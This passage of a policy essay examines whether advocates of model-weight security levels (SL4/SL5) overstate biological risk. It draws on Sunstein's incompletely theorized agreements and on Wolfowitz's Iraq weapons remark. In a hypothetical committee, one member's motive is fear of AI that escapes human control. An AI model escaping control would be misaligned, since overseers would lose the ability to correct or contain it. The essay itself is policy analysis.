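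NTIA is also open about having mixed reasons, including a strategic one. Consecutive sentences on its page mention biological weapons and the danger that "countries of concern" will gain an advantage in AI research.

Still, few voters or legislators read these documents, so an advocate could be frank in a technical framework and leave a misleading impression in a speech. Researchers could test this by asking legislators which thieves they think SL5 is meant to stop. If most answered "bioterrorists", and many withdrew their support after learning the other reasons for SL5, the charge that advocates mislead people would be much stronger. Nobody appears to have done such a survey.

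### Agreement without shared reasons

People often support the same policy for different reasons, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended this as a good way to settle disputes. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observes that participants in legal disputes can agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When they disagree about something abstract, they turn to something more specific. He thinks such agreements are an important source of social stability and let people with different beliefs show each other respect. His lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* extend the idea from courts to democratic discussion.

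A committee could use this method to choose a security level. One member might fear a pandemic, another Chinese military power, and a third AI that escapes human control. They could all vote to keep a particular model at SL4, even if they never agree on which danger is greatest. If each had to accept the others' reasons first, they might never protect the model.

Sunstein's defence works better for leaving deeper reasons unstated than for misstating them. The committee could honestly announce that its members support SL4 for different reasons. If it instead announced that the purpose of SL4 is to prevent bioterrorism, when two of the three members mainly wanted something else, the announcement would be simpler but would misinform anyone who used it to judge whether the policy was working.

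Agreement can also hide a dispute about the policy itself. Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) distinguishes agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", from agreements on particular practices. "Developers should secure their weights" is closer to an abstract phrase. Hendrycks and colleagues could endorse it and mean protection against terrorists, while the SL5 Task Force could mean protection against the most capable states. They would discover this disagreement when the shielding had to be funded.

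Even if the committee members agreed on SL4, they would need to explain its purpose, because conditions change. A coalition can postpone arguments about purpose but should expect to have them later. If developers learned to remove dangerous biological knowledge cheaply, for example, the member who feared a pandemic might want to relax security, while the other two would not.

### Wolfowitz and the agreed reason for war

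The Iraq war is a warning about building support on one agreed reason. The US government had emphasised Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, but in May 2003, weeks after the American-led invasion, American inspectors were failing to find them. *Vanity Fair* quoted Paul Wolfowitz, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, as saying in interviews that month that officials had settled on the weapons for bureaucratic reasons, "because it was the one reason everyone could agree on". The passage reprinted in the Washington Examiner's *What Wolfowitz Really Said* presents this as an admission that the weapons had never been the most important reason for war.

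The quotation CNN (2003) showed on air was shorter than what Wolfowitz had said. The Pentagon published a transcript, and the Acronym Institute's *We Had The Coalition We Needed. We Went To War* reproduces the relevant passage as an interviewer later read it to him. Wolfowitz said that, for reasons to do with the government bureaucracy, "we settled on one issue that everyone could agree on", but he added that there had always been three fundamental concerns: the weapons, Iraq's support for terrorism, and its criminal treatment of its own people.

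In the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary Wolfowitz Interview with Karen DeYoung, Washington Post* (2003), Wolfowitz explained the remark by saying that intelligence agencies had argued about Iraq's links to terrorism but hardly at all about its weapons. He added that the president's main concern had always been the connection between the two. On this account, officials emphasised the weapons because the evidence for them seemed least disputed, not because they would frighten the public most. That is a more respectable motive, although Wolfowitz was defending himself after the remark had caused a scandal.

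In another interview, reproduced in Scoop's *Wolfowitz Interview with Maria Ressa, CNN International*, Wolfowitz called the published version a misquote. That was an overstatement, because the transcript contains much the same admission. Some press reports made the opposite mistake, claiming that the real reason for the war was to let American troops leave Saudi Arabia. In the transcript passage that Washington Monthly quotes, Wolfowitz mentions the withdrawal as one of the things that were "different now".

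The full remark is therefore good evidence that officials emphasised one reason because they could agree on it. It gives little reason to think they concealed the others, since Wolfowitz pointed out that Secretary of State Colin Powell had presented all three to the United Nations. The remark doesn't show whether the government exaggerated the intelligence about weapons.

### What happened when the weapons did not appear

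Wolfowitz had in effect applied the standalone test to one of his own reasons when he said that Iraq's treatment of its people was by itself a reason to help them, but not to risk American lives on the scale of the war. He also acknowledged that officials disagreed most about the links to terrorism. According to the Acronym Institute, the NBC interviewer Tim Russert put these statements together in July 2003 and asked what the rationale for the war was if there were no weapons, the terrorist links were in dispute and Iraq's treatment of its people was not enough.

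Wolfowitz answered that a government has to go to war based on its best assessment at the time, and may learn something different afterwards. That is a fair way to judge whether a decision was reasonable, if the government assessed the evidence honestly. But his answer could not restore confidence in the reason officials had emphasised.

John Deutch, a former director of the CIA, warned Congress that if inspectors found no weapons in Iraq, or only a residual capability, the main American justification for the war would have proved "not to be credible". This might also damage later policies, he said, because people would doubt the next American intelligence warning about such weapons, for example in North Korea. Inspectors never found the stockpiles. People could likewise doubt AI developers who overstated biological risk today and later had much better evidence of it.

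The comparison fails because the war killed many people and nobody could undo it, whereas a company can relax its security if a danger proves smaller than expected. The other three reasons for protecting weights might also still justify SL4 even without the biological risk, whereas it's not clear that Wolfowitz's remaining reasons justified the war once the weapons were ruled out.

Biological risk from AI is harder to verify than the claim that Iraq had large weapons stockpiles in 2003, which inspectors could eventually check. The risk is a forecast about models that keep changing, and Anthropic notes that laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A trial that finds little risk may therefore weaken support for protecting weights without settling whether the danger is real, and advocates can always reply that the next model will be different.

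If-then commitments reduce this problem somewhat. A developer promises stronger security only if a model reaches a threshold, so finding that today's models are safe does not discredit the promise. The Carnegie Endowment primer argues that people who disagree about when dangerous abilities will arrive can accept the same commitment. Those who expect the abilities soon also expect the safeguards to take effect soon, while those who doubt the abilities will ever arrive expect that little more than testing will be needed. But this works only if tests can show when a model has crossed the threshold, and biological tests have not been clear enough to do so.

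### Wider support and the wrong thief

Emphasising biological risk has had some success. Anthropic says it developed better classifiers against biological and chemical misuse because of its policy. It also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks.

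These results are useful, but none is a broad agreement to pay for SL4 or SL5. Anthropic concedes that it mostly failed to create the consensus it had hoped for. Because it was uncertain whether models had crossed the biological thresholds, it had a weak case for asking others to act. Anthropic also blames a political climate hostile to regulation, so clearer evidence might not have been enough. An advocate who had relied only on biological risk would have had few arguments left.

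Using biological risk as the public justification could also lead to the wrong level of security. A company's board that approves a budget to stop bioterrorists can reasonably question paying for defences needed only against a foreign intelligence service. The security team might then stop at SL3, even though the people who campaigned for the budget were mainly worried about states. Conversely, a government might require SL5 because it believes this would keep biological knowledge from terrorists, even though they could still get equally useful open-weight models.

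Hersman and Nelson describe a similar distortion in safety testing. They think companies and researchers focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little on states and organised terrorist groups. Tests for that danger also provide little information about chemical weapons or explosives, which require different technical steps. They are writing about what models can help people do, not about theft, but a security team that pictured the same attacker would prepare for a lone thief rather than a state or organised group.

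Advocates can reduce both problems by naming the attacker and the reason for each security level. They could argue for SL3 because of terrorists, SL4 because of new biological weapons and automated research, and SL5 because a state might make the theft a top priority. This argument would be less memorable than one about biological risk alone and would probably attract fewer supporters at first. But if a trial found less biological risk than expected, only the parts of the case that depended on that risk would be weaker, and supporters would have less reason to feel deceived.

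### Would the advocate drop the demand?

One test of how much biology matters to an advocate is whether they would still want SL4 or SL5 if vaccines, screening and better air filters made an engineered pandemic no more dangerous than an ordinary flu season.

This is the removal test applied to a person's reasons. Advocates who would drop the demand if there were no biological risk depend on the biological argument. If they would keep the demand, they have other sufficient reasons, but that doesn't make the biological argument insincere. A person can have two adequate reasons for a policy and mention the one the audience is more likely to accept. This is misleading if the person claims that biology is the only reason, or hides the other reasons from people who would object to them.

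The question should cover which security level an advocate would want without biological risk, as well as whether they would still want protection. Someone who wants SL5 today might accept SL3 if biological risk disappeared, or might still want SL5. Google and Anthropic would still recommend SL4 for automated research, but Anthropic would no longer have a reason to recommend it for a model that was dangerous only in biology. Hendrycks and colleagues would still want to keep weights from terrorists, who could use them for hacking, but would lose much of their argument for banning open-weight models with expert virology skills.

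People are not held to their answers to hypothetical questions, and they do not always know their own motives. In a better version of the test, advocates would write down in advance which biological findings would make them accept a lower security level, and how much lower. If they later got those findings and still demanded the same security, they would have to explain what other reason justified it.

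Critics should also say whether they would accept restrictions on publishing a model's weights if a careful trial showed that the model greatly helped novices make a dangerous pathogen. A critic who would still oppose the restrictions has some other reason, such as a belief in open research or a fear of concentrated power. That may be a good reason, but the critic would then be using doubts about biological risk to defend a position held for other reasons, which is much the same thing they accuse advocates of doing.
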